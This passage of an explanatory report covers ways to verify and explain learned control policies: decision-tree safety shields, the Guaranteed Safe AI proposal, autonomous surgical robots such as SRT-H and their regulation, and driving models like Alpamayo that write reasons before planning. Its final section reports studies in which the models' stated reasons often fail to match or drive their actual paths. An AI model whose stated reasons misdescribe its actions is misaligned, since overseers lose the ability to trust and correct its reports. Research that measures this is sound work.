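| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

In the largest case, a user trying to understand one situation reads two trees of about 50 nodes instead of a table with 232,216 entries. Computing that shield took 50 seconds on a laptop, and no tree in the motorway tasks took more than 17.4 seconds to learn. The first tree classifies every state correctly, so it avoids the main weakness of the traffic-signal formulas, which often disagreed with the networks they came from.

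The shield's requirement is easier to question because people can read it. On the motorway, the shield enforces a distance of 20 metres at speeds between 20 and 29 m/s. With the cautious values used above, RSS requires 40 metres at 20 m/s and 75 metres at 29 m/s. The shield can therefore be correct for its simulated traffic but far too permissive on a real road.

The trees explain only the shield. When several actions are safe, the neural policy's reasons for choosing one remain hidden. The short trees also depend on quantities, such as the distance to the nearest car, that an engineer may have to supply. Rieder and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people understand the trees. The small number of nodes makes it plausible that they do, but 57 are still a lot to read while a car is moving, so the trees are probably more useful to inspectors than to drivers.

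### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to powerful AI systems in general, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. In RSS, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking. The specification is that the car never hits the one in front, and the induction supplies the proof.

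The main objection is that nobody can prove the world model. The premise that a tyre delivers 4 m/s², for example, comes from measurement. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the best we can expect are guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world. The most worrying uses of AI may also be the hardest to model. A model of two cars in one lane needs only a few numbers, and one wrong number turned a safe distance into a 39 km/h collision. A model of how an AI system could affect a human body or an economy would need far more.

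Defenders reply that the proposal only ever offered guarantees relative to a world model, and Nora Ammann, a co-author, answered critics along these lines in 2025. The model also doesn't have to be exact. It can include a range of possibilities, as RSS does when it allows the front car to brake in any way up to a limit. Wider ranges make the model more likely to be true, but they also make the system more cautious, sometimes extremely so, as with the 727-metre following distance.

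Another reply is to compare the model with reality during operation and switch to a backup policy when they disagree. This can work if the disagreement appears early, for example when a thermometer reading indicates a risk of ice. It works less well if a car is following at 12.8 metres and the first sign that its tyres deliver only half the assumed braking comes during an emergency stop. Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars could test their brakes occasionally, so that such an error is detected while there is still room to drop back.

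## Surgical robots with a perfect trial record and small verified policies

Living tissue stretches, bleeds, moves with every breath and differs between patients, so a few numbers can't describe it as they can two braking cars. Researchers who train surgical policies have therefore had to choose between realism and verification. The best-known surgical policy works from camera images and has succeeded in every trial, but its networks are far too large to verify. Researchers have verified only tiny policies that do simpler jobs in simulation.

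### How SRT-H clips and cuts

In July 2025, a team from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and the company Optosurgical reported that a robot had carried out a central phase of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs with no surgeon at the controls. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two learned policies, one that plans in words and one that moves the instruments.

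Before removing the gallbladder, a surgeon uses metal clips to close two tubes, the cystic duct (which carries bile) and the cystic artery, and cuts each one between the clips. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this phase into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, returning to a home position after each of these four actions so that someone can load a clip or change the tool. The four actions and four returns make eight tasks, which the robot repeats on the right tube.

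The robot is a da Vinci, a widely used model that surgeons normally steer from a console. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how the two policies share the work:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that films the operation, and produces a task instruction such as "place second clip on left tube".
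2. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag that indicates whether the robot needs correcting.
3. The flag determines which of the two instructions the low-level policy receives.
4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from a small camera on each instrument, and generates about two seconds of motion.

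The high-level policy predicted the right task instruction 97% of the time and the right flag 95% of the time. It chose the right corrective instruction, from 18 kinds of movement, 70% of the time.

Both policies learned by imitation. Hansen and colleagues report that two research assistants, who had no clinical jobs and were trained by a surgical resident, steered a robot through about 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, which produced about 20 hours of recordings. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025), which relays the university's announcement, instead describes the robot as having watched videos of surgeons.

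More than 5,000 of the demonstrations start from a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and show how to recover from it, which is rare in ordinary behavioural cloning data. But the recordings contain very few real cuts. To reuse each organ, the assistants practised with clips that didn't lock and scissors that didn't quite close, and cut a tube only in the last repetition. With 34 organs and two tubes in each, there were at most 68 real cuts.

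### Eight successes and about 48 corrections

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on all eight test organs, none of which were in its training data. It also worked when the researchers changed the starting position or added a dye that looked like blood. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself six times per operation on average, or about 48 times across the 136 tasks.

The *SRT-H* project page shows three of these corrections. In one the gripper missed the gallbladder, in another the clip applier overshot its target, and in the third it reached for both tubes at once. The low-level policy evidently makes frequent mistakes, and the perfect record depends on the high-level policy detecting them in time. That is possible while a clip applier is still open, but no correction can undo a cut, and scissors can close in less than the three seconds between two instructions.

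Kim and colleagues also tested four altered versions of the system. The first had no corrective instructions, and the second had no cameras on the instruments. The third skipped a training stage, similar to step 3 of VIPER, in which the high-level policy learned from situations the robot itself had reached. The fourth used a single policy instead of two. They compared success, duration and recovery from mistakes, and concluded that the two-level design makes the robot better at recovering.

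Other work suggests that the extra cameras matter a great deal. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of policy to grasp a surgical thread on a silicone pad. With two cameras, the policies succeeded in 50% to 75% of 20 attempts, and most failures came from misjudging depth. Removing either camera made all four substantially worse. Keyhole surgery often provides only one endoscope view, so a hospital may not be able to give SRT-H the images it was trained on.

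The trials were autonomous in that nobody steered the instruments, but people still loaded every clip and swapped the tools while the robot paused. Before the 17 tasks began, a person also had to clear away the tissue around the organ and expose the two tubes. In the training-data set-up that Hansen and colleagues describe, a third robot arm held the organ still, a rack supported it from below and a clamp kept the bile from leaking.

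The researchers also compared SRT-H with an expert surgeon. The robot took about 41% longer but moved its instruments less and more smoothly. The researchers had modified the instruments to make the clipping and cutting motions without clipping or cutting anything, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore gives no evidence about whose clips would hold.

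### What eight operations can rule out

Eight trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, by the bound for clean records:

1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31

Counting the robot's 136 completed tasks instead of its eight operations gives the same upper limit on the failure rate per operation. The 136 tasks without a failure limit the failure rate per task to 2.2%, and an operation of 17 tasks that each fail 2.2% of the time fails 31% of the time. Counting tasks also requires the doubtful assumption that tasks on one organ are independent.

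The complication surgeons fear most in gallbladder removal is injury to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. In 2003, David Flum and colleagues reported in JAMA that this had happened to 0.5% of nearly 1.6 million American Medicare patients. Surgeons often quote figures nearer 0.3% for keyhole operations. Hansen and colleagues put the number of gallbladder removals in the United States at more than 750,000 a year, so even a 0.3% rate means over 2,000 injured patients a year.

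To exclude a rate of 0.3% with 95% confidence, a robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury. To exclude 0.5%, it would need about 600. Even a robot that injured only one patient in 1,000, a third of the 0.3% rate, would have just a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. A realistic trial would therefore have to allow for a few injuries and include more operations.

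The pig trials' success rate measures completed tasks, while the surgeons' rate measures harm to patients, some of which appears days later as a leak. Many bile duct injuries begin before any clipping, when the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct. In SRT-H's trials, people had already exposed the right tubes. A thousand perfect runs of the 17 tasks would show that the robot can clip and cut what a person has prepared, but the risk of preparing the wrong tube would remain.

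### Bleeding, breathing and unusual anatomy

An organ on a bench doesn't move with breathing or bleed when the robot nicks it. In a living patient, blood can also hide the tubes from the camera, an effect that red dye on the organ's surface only partly imitates. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review, predicts that breathing motion and nearby large blood vessels will delay autonomous robots in chest surgery.

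SRT-H's training data also left out unusual anatomy. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs, for example because the artery crossed the duct or split into branches. The policy's instructions refer to a "left tube", typically the duct, and a "right tube". If the two are swapped, little may go wrong, because the robot clips and cuts both. A third tube would be more dangerous, because none of the 17 tasks includes a check that the robot has the correct two.

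Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) have begun to test such cases deliberately in *SurgVIL*, where policies had to cut gallbladder tissue in which the duct and artery had switched places or were only partly exposed. They added videos of realistic surgical scenes to demonstrations on plastic models, and report that this substantially improved performance on real tissue and in unfamiliar settings.

Videos are plentiful, but they don't record how the instruments moved, and manufacturers and regulations often restrict access to that information. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the movements from the images. For the scissors, the estimated position is off by 9.5 millimetres on average, more than the width of a typical cystic duct. These estimates may be good enough to teach a policy what tissue looks like, but it still has to learn precise movements from the plastic models.

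Learned policies have also operated on live animals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a policy on these demonstrations and let it operate on four other rabbits, where it cut with an electric current. It completed three of the operations. In the fourth, a program that guards the robot's joint limits stopped the arm at hand-over, before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

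This is much more realistic than a test on a dead organ, but three successes in the three operations where the policy acted are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The surgeon also played a larger part, pressing a key to tell the policy which phase of the operation it was in, as well as placing the instruments. A program was meant to recognise the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of the policy's steps. In earlier simulator tests, replacing the correct phase with such a program's estimate cut the share of runs that reached and gripped the tissue safely from 81% to 25%.

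In the simulator, policies that copied the demonstrations more closely behaved more dangerously. As Yee and colleagues adapted more of the network's image-processing layers to their recordings, the average error on held-out demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A developer who chose the version with the smallest error would have picked the most dangerous one. Each version had only 16 runs, but the difference between 6% and 69% is too large to blame on chance.

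### What the worded instructions reveal

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* credits SRT-H's language interface with making its decisions interpretable, which is partly right. The instruction is an input to the low-level policy, so it can influence the motion, unlike an explanation written afterwards. People can also intervene through the same interface. For example, the robot responds when they tell it to move its left arm a bit to the left.

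The instruction names only the planned step, not why the high-level policy chose it or how the robot will carry it out. The low-level policy, which nobody can interpret, determines exactly where on the tube the clip will go, at what angle, and how hard the other arm will pull. When the clip applier reached for both tubes, the instruction to clip the left one may have been correct, so a supervisor who relied on it would have seen nothing wrong.

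Researchers could measure how strongly the instructions control the motion by keeping the images fixed, changing the instruction and recording how much the planned movement changes. This would help explain why all eight operations succeeded although the corrective instructions are right only 70% of the time. Perhaps a poor correction does little harm before a better one replaces it three seconds later. Or the low-level policy may rely mostly on the images, in which case the instructions would be a less faithful account of its behaviour than they appear.

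Because the instructions are in words and the 17 tasks have a fixed order, a few lines of code could block any instruction to cut a tube before the robot has received three instructions to clip it. An inspector could read and completely verify this safety filter on the plan, but it would not establish that the three clips are actually on the tube.

### A verified policy that still moves towards the spine

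Proofs about the movements themselves exist only for much smaller networks. The two main examples come largely from the same research group in Verona. Neither paper reports how many neurons are in the hidden layers, but the networks' inputs and outputs show how small the problems are.

| | Tissue retraction (2021) | Colonoscopy (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 7 continuous numbers and whether the gripper is open | 16 brightness values |
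| Actions | step of 0.5 mm, or none, along each of three axes | steer up, down, left or right, or go straight |
| Properties checked | 11 | 4 |
| Tested on | simulator | simulator |

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to lift fat away from a kidney tumour. Its inputs are the positions of the instrument's tip and the target, the distance between them and the state of the gripper. During training, the policy lost reward whenever the tip left a safe workspace or the arm touched an organ. Each of the 11 properties concerns one boundary of that workspace, in either the approach or the lifting phase.

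Like the aviation tools, their program bounds the network's outputs, and wherever the bounds are too loose, it splits the range of inputs into smaller boxes. It then adds up the boxes in which the network chooses a forbidden movement. The share of the input range they cover is the violation rate, which is more informative than a yes or no.

The average violation rate was 3.07%, compared with 27.02% for a policy trained without the penalty. Both policies exposed about the same amount of the tumour, so the penalty barely reduced performance. All the violations involved two of the 11 properties, the limit on the side of the spine, with a rate of 24.4%, and one other limit, with a rate of 9.4%.

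Pore and colleagues trained another policy with penalties for only some of the boundaries. It never broke the limit near the spine but broke a different one on 100% of the range. The penalties evidently compete, as one would expect when training adds them all into a single reward.

Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but that is only true if the policy doesn't visit the bad boxes more often than their size suggests. A policy that spent most of its time in the bad quarter near the spine would break the safety limit there far more often than 24.4% of the time. In 1,000 simulated runs the policy rarely entered such states, which is reassuring, but this is again evidence from trials. The proof measures how unsafe the network is and identifies the dangerous states, but it doesn't certify the policy as safe.

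For limits this simple, a safety filter would be easier than a proof about the network. The tip moves by at most half a millimetre along each axis, so a program can calculate its next position and block any step that leaves the workspace. Pore and colleagues list a check during operation as future work.

### Three colonoscopy policies out of 300

Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, used verification to select a policy. Their simulated endoscope was a camera capsule that moved through the colon. To keep the network small, they divided each image into a four-by-four grid and gave the network only the average brightness of each square. A bright area usually means the wall is close, because the wall reflects the endoscope's light.

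Each of the four properties covers one side of the image. For the upper side, the network must not steer up if the top row has brightness values between 0.8 and 1 and the other squares have values between 0 and 0.6. The researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a constrained version that also limits average contact with the wall. They trained 5,000 policies from different random starting points, kept the best 300 of each kind and ran a verifier on all of them.

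| Wall is close on this side | Ordinary policies that may steer into it | Constrained policies that may steer into it |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Bottom | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that satisfy all four properties | 0 | 3 |

These policies were the best by the usual standards, and both training methods achieved a 100% success rate in reaching the end of all four simulated colons. Yet 297 of the 300 constrained policies, and every ordinary one, would steer towards a nearby wall for at least one permitted input. In one case, a safe decision became unsafe when the brightness of a single square changed by 0.18, creating an image that tests might never produce.

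Choosing three policies out of 300 does not weaken the proofs about them. Each proof shows that a property holds for all inputs, and it stays valid however many other policies failed. The same selection would undermine a clean trial record, because a policy can pass 20 tests by chance.

The verified properties are weaker than the phrase "completely safe", which Corsi and colleagues use for the three policies, suggests. They don't apply when a square's brightness lies between 0.6 and 0.8, or when the wall fills only half a row. They also cover only single decisions. The capsule moves forward at 3 millimetres per second whatever the network outputs, and it turns by only about one degree per second. In ten seconds it travels three centimetres and turns by about ten degrees, so it can hit a wall without steering towards it. Corsi and colleagues allowed for contact in training, where they set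 a limit of 500 time steps against the wall per run on average. To show that the capsule never presses dangerously hard, they would need a closed-loop proof with a model of the colon.

### Why the proofs do not extend to SRT-H

The first obstacle is the size of the input. If a verifier halves the range of every input just once, the seven continuous inputs of the retraction policy give 128 boxes, and the 16 brightness values give 65,536. A colour image of 960 by 540 pixels, the size at which Hansen and colleagues stored the endoscope's view, contains about 1.6 million numbers, so the number of boxes would have about 468,000 digits.

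Better verifiers avoid much of this splitting, but they also perform poorly on the type of network SRT-H uses. The vision transformers that the winner of the 2026 verification competition had so much difficulty verifying had at most 76,000 parameters, while the standard image-processing network in SRT-H's high-level policy has about 28 million. Shrinking the image to 16 squares, as Corsi and colleagues did, would make verification manageable, but a duct a few millimetres wide would no longer be visible.

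A faster verifier would still need a specification, and writing one is the harder problem. The colonoscopy network's specification expressed "the wall is close" as a range of brightness values, but no such formula identifies every image in which the scissors are about to close on the main bile duct. The forbidden outcome is just as difficult to define, because a pull that is safe for one patient's tissue may tear another's.

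The written criteria that researchers use to score trials fall far short of a specification. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates surgical policies in a learned video simulator, a successful cut requires the scissors to move between the second and third clips, pull the duct a few millimetres aside and close. A person can judge this from a video, but the criteria set no limit on force and don't mention damage to anything nearby.

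A closed-loop proof would also need equations for the tissue. Yee and colleagues gave the organs in their simulator a typical soft-tissue stiffness without measuring the real specimens. They used the simulator only to compare policies, and the assumption is reasonable for that, but it would be a weak premise for a guarantee.

Engineers can still enforce limits that don't depend on recognising tissue. In the rabbit operations, the current could flow only if the policy's output for it passed a threshold twice in a row, the jaw of the cutting instrument was closed, and the operator had armed the system and released a lock. The robot would also have stopped if an instrument had deviated more than 5 millimetres from its entry point, and the largest deviation under the policy was 0.84 millimetres. An outside body could check these rules without understanding the network. But a sensor that detects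 a closed jaw can't distinguish the appendix from the bowel.

### Levels of autonomy and what the FDA has cleared

Surgical researchers describe autonomy on a scale that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017, modelled on the levels for automated driving.

| Level | Name | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | follows the surgeon's movements |
| 1 | Robot assistance | helps or guides while the surgeon stays in control |
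| 2 | Task autonomy | performs a task that the surgeon has chosen |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | plans a task and adjusts the plan as it works |
| 4 | High autonomy | plans and performs a sequence of tasks |
| 5 | Full autonomy | performs a whole operation without a surgeon |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared 49 surgical robots from 2015 to 2023. About 86% were at Level 1 autonomy and 6% at Level 3, leaving 8% for Level 2. That count starts at Level 1, whereas *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, assigns most commercial systems to Level 0.

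On this scale, the rabbit policy is at Level 2 because the surgeon chose each phase. SRT-H resembles Level 4 during its 17 tasks, although their order is fixed and people handle the clips and tools. The levels describe who makes the decisions, not how often those decisions are wrong, so a robot can reach a high level in a laboratory with very little evidence of safety.

Manufacturers bring most surgical robots to the American market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A robot that decides for itself where to cut has no obvious predecessor, so its manufacturer would probably have to use the route for new types of device or, if the FDA considered the risk high enough, the full approval process with clinical evidence.

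Developers want to keep retraining learned policies, but a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application. A 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" instead. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

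For a system like SRT-H, such a plan might allow retraining on recordings from more hospitals if each new version passes agreed tests. The FDA would rely on those tests because it would not examine each version in advance. If the protocol required eight clean operations, an update that passed could still fail up to 31% of the time. A convincing protocol would need far more trials per update, or strict limits on what an update may change.

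In September 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance for surgical robots. It also planned a two-day public workshop on how to evaluate systems with autonomous or remote capabilities (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*), so the agency is still working out what evidence to ask for.

Hospitals haven't moved to learned autonomy. *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (Science Friday, 2025) reports that robots take part in almost a quarter of operations in the United States, with surgeons controlling their movements. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, September 2026) describes the same division of labour.

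If learned policies reach patients, a surgeon will almost certainly watch the first thousand operations. This protects the patients, but when the surgeon takes over, nobody finds out whether the policy would have cut the wrong duct or corrected itself, as SRT-H did about six times per organ. Counting every takeover as a failure would keep the bound on the failure rate valid, but it would make 1,000 failure-free operations much harder to achieve.

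## Driving models that state their reasons

SRT-H's instructions give the surgical robot's next step but not the reason for it. Several driving models now also write a reason, such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian", before they plan a path. Developers offer these sentences as a way to understand networks that have become harder to inspect. The sentences help only if they describe what actually made the car brake, and recent experiments give reason to doubt that they do.

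### One network from camera to path

A conventional automated car splits driving among modules. One finds the vehicles and people around the car, another predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses a path. The modules pass each other lists that an engineer can read, with entries such as "cyclist, 22 metres ahead, 4 m/s". If the car fails to brake for the cyclist, the engineer can check whether that entry was on the list. If it was, the fault lies in the prediction or the plan.

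End-to-end driving replaces these modules with a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. Engineers train it mostly by imitation, on recordings of human drivers. The whole network learns together, so it can use cues that no list has a field for, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. But it doesn't produce those lists, and the numbers that pass between its layers have no assigned meaning, so nobody can simply look up whether it detected the cyclist. The RSS distance rule needs the gap and the two speeds, which the network doesn't output either, so an engineer who wants to enforce the rule has to run a separate perception system beside the network.

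### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the best-documented attempt to put something readable back. The system in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) works as follows:

1. An encoder converts images from two front cameras, along with the car's own recent motion, into a form that a language model can process.
2. The language model writes a short reason of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words).
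3. A smaller network, the action expert, receives the language model's internal data on the images, the motion and the reason. It starts from random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of values, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature.
4. Equations of motion turn these pairs into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

If x stands for the images and motion, c for the reason and a for the path, the model's probabilities factor as

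p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) · p(a | c, x)

The last term contains both c and x, so the path can depend on the stated reason. But the action expert also receives the image data directly and may make little use of the reason. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes other designs in which the text and path come from the same visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

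On a workstation graphics card, the process took 99 milliseconds, 70 of which were spent writing the reason. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in 70 milliseconds.

NVIDIA advertises the sentences its Alpamayo models generate as explaining why a vehicle makes specific decisions. At the launch in January 2026, however, it presented Alpamayo as a set of teacher models for smaller networks rather than as software to run in the car, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026). If a smaller network drives and Alpamayo supplies the reasons, each sentence is an explanation by one model of a decision made by another.

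### Teaching a model to name causes

Earlier collections of driving explanations contained vague advice ("please be cautious"), irrelevant scenery, and causes that appeared on the video only after the driver had reacted. The NVIDIA team tried to avoid all of these in its own dataset, Chain of Causation, which covers 700,000 video segments. Human annotators followed this procedure:

1. Take a clip in which the driver makes a clear decision, and mark a moment about half a second before the driver reacts.
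2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment, and note anything that could affect the decision, such as a red light or a stopped lorry.
3. Watch the next six seconds, and pick what the driver did from a fixed list, with at most one choice for speed and one for steering.
4. Write a reason that links this decision to the causes noted in step 2.

Language models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the data in a similar way. GPT-5 also graded the results, and its grades agreed with human graders' in 92% of cases. The structured reasons scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones on cause and effect.

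The procedure stops annotators from citing a cause that the driver could not yet have seen. It cannot establish why the driver braked, because annotators only infer the reason from the video. Their explanations also concern the human driver's decision. A model trained on them learns to write what an annotator would have written, which may not be what determines the model's own path.

### Rewarding agreement

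The team therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the first, another model grades each reason from 0 to 5 against the reference reason. For the second, a program translates the planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and awards a point if the actions match the reason in both speed and steering. The third favours smooth, collision-free paths close to the human driver's. The table shows the effect on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

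| Training | Path error | Grade of reason | Reason and path agree | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reward for good reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reward for agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reward for safe paths | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model only for good reasons made its text much better, but the text matched the driving less often, so good text is poor evidence about the model's path. Rewarding agreement between the reasons and the driving fixed the mismatch but did not reduce close encounters, which fell substantially only when the team penalised unsafe paths directly.

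The team also compared Alpamayo-R1 with a model trained on the same clips to output paths without reasons. Each model proposed six paths for difficult recorded scenes. Alpamayo-R1's closest path was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 metres for the other model. These figures count only the closest of the six paths, which may not be the one a real car would follow.

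In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for the baseline. Close encounters fell from 4% (±3 percentage points) to 3% (±2), a difference of less than one scenario. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in close encounters, but in the detailed results that figure is the reduction in leaving the road. The other vehicles replayed recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

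Alpamayo 2 Super, a much larger version with 34 billion parameters, followed in August 2026. It takes images from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA reports an average path error of 0.911 metres, again for the best of six, against 0.916 for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. In simulation it scored 1.50 against 1.37. Its reasoning score rose from 0.414 to 0.433, still below the 0.502 of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. NVIDIA says developers can use the stated reasons to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action, but the published results include no test of whether the stated reason influences the path. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes NVIDIA's work on versions that fit a car's own computer.

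Good scores in the simulator don't seem to require a model of this kind. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the first Alpamayo model. After less than a day of training on eight GPUs, it outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator.

### Editing the reason and editing the scene

To test faithfulness, or whether the stated reason produced the action, researchers can keep the images fixed, change or delete the stated reason, and measure how far the path moves. They can also change the scene, for example by erasing the pedestrian the reason mentions, and check whether both the reason and the path change.

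Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did both with four driving models. Rewording alone can change a network's output, so they also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the paraphrase's effect. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when the cameras went blank. The table gives the average shift in the path for three models on 349 recorded driving events.

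| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | 0.005 m |
| Replace it with meaningless tokens | 0.44 m | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

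AutoVLA's path depends more on whether there is any text than on the text's content. For Alpamayo 1.5, the opposite is true. A false reason shifts its path by about half a metre, but deleting the true reason changes almost nothing. The stated reason can influence Alpamayo's path, but in ordinary use the images already seem to provide the same information.

Low sensitivity to a false reason can make a car safer. If someone inserts "the road is clear" while a pedestrian is crossing, the car should ignore the text. But if the car can ignore a stated reason, an investigator can't assume that the reason produced the car's action.

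Manalu and colleagues then compared the models' unaltered reasons with their paths. Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons included a move to the left or right in 155 scenes, and the path ended on the stated side in 71 of them (46%), about the rate expected by chance. The path matched in 59 of 121 scenes (49%) for Alpamayo-R1. For AutoVLA, it matched in 66 of 74 (89%) on the same set of events and 187 of 202 (93%) on another. The measure may understate how well the Alpamayo models' paths match their reasons, which often describe a brief nudge around an obstacle. The car then returns to its lane, and a bend in the road can determine on which side the path ends.

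When Manalu and colleagues erased an object cited in the model's reason, the new reason never included it, so the text evidently responds to the images. But the new path did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre, and they don't report how often this happened.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results when hazards were added. An image generator added fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 street scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of scenes, and its path was appropriate in 15.4%. Both were appropriate and consistent with each other in 4.6%, or about three scenes. In one failure, the stated reason was to yield to a cyclist, but the model steered without slowing down. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because a language model judged the responses and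 none of the driving models had trained on generated images.

Other studies point the same way:

- In 2025, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Planning stayed strong without it, and they suggested that the reasoning was a by-product of training.
- *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites an experiment in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, in some cases enough to cause collisions, while its stated reasons stayed the same.
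- Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in traffic scenes. Accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the planned paths (a correlation of −0.1 with path error).

Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons and found no change in its path. They tried this in a single scene, so the shifts that Manalu and colleagues measured over hundreds of events are better evidence.

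### The cyclist and the shadow

Suppose a car approaches a cyclist on a sunny afternoon, and a bridge casts a dark shadow across the road just ahead. The model writes "slow down for the cyclist" and the car brakes. The reason names a real cyclist, braking is the right response, and the path matches the sentence. A consistency check passes. But the network may have learned to brake for dark patches on the road. These three policies behave identically in the original scene:

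| Scene | Brakes only for cyclists | Brakes only for shadows | Brakes for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and shadow | brakes | brakes | brakes |
| Shadow only | keeps speed | brakes | brakes |
| Cyclist only | brakes | keeps speed | brakes |

Erasing the cyclist shows whether the car would have braked anyway, but not whether the cyclist is safe, because the last two policies both brake when only the shadow remains. To tell them apart, the tester must erase the shadow and keep the cyclist. The policy that brakes only for shadows will then drive into the cyclist, as it would on any cloudy day, though it might still write "slow down for the cyclist".

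Editing the sentence tests whether it affects the driving, which is a separate question from whether it is accurate. In a policy that brakes only for cyclists, the image of the cyclist might cause the braking and the sentence separately. Changing the sentence would then have no effect on the braking, even though the sentence correctly names the cause. An accurate sentence could be enough for an accident investigator, but not for a supervisor who hoped to control the car by correcting its reasoning.

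Alpamayo's training rewards agreement between the stated reason and the path, but the reward is the same whether the path follows from the reason or both follow independently from the images. AutoVLA's paths nearly always matched its stated reasons, yet on the set where it scored 187 of 202, inserting a decision from another scene moved the path by an average of only one centimetre. Part of the reasoning text was left unedited, which may partly explain why the path moved so little.

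Foutter and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that the steps of a model's reasoning must be consistent if each one produces the next, but that consistent steps can also accompany an action computed some other way. They still trained a second model to check five links between scene, reasoning and path, and used its results to reward the driving model. On drives in Germany, 61.4% of the driving model's outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. Its average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres rather than 4.17. Such training is useful for removing obvious contradictions, but it can't guarantee that the remaining reasons are the ones that produced the action.

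### What explanations do for people

Even a faithful explanation might not help anyone. The best-known test of whether explanations help is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021. In a series of experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its output.

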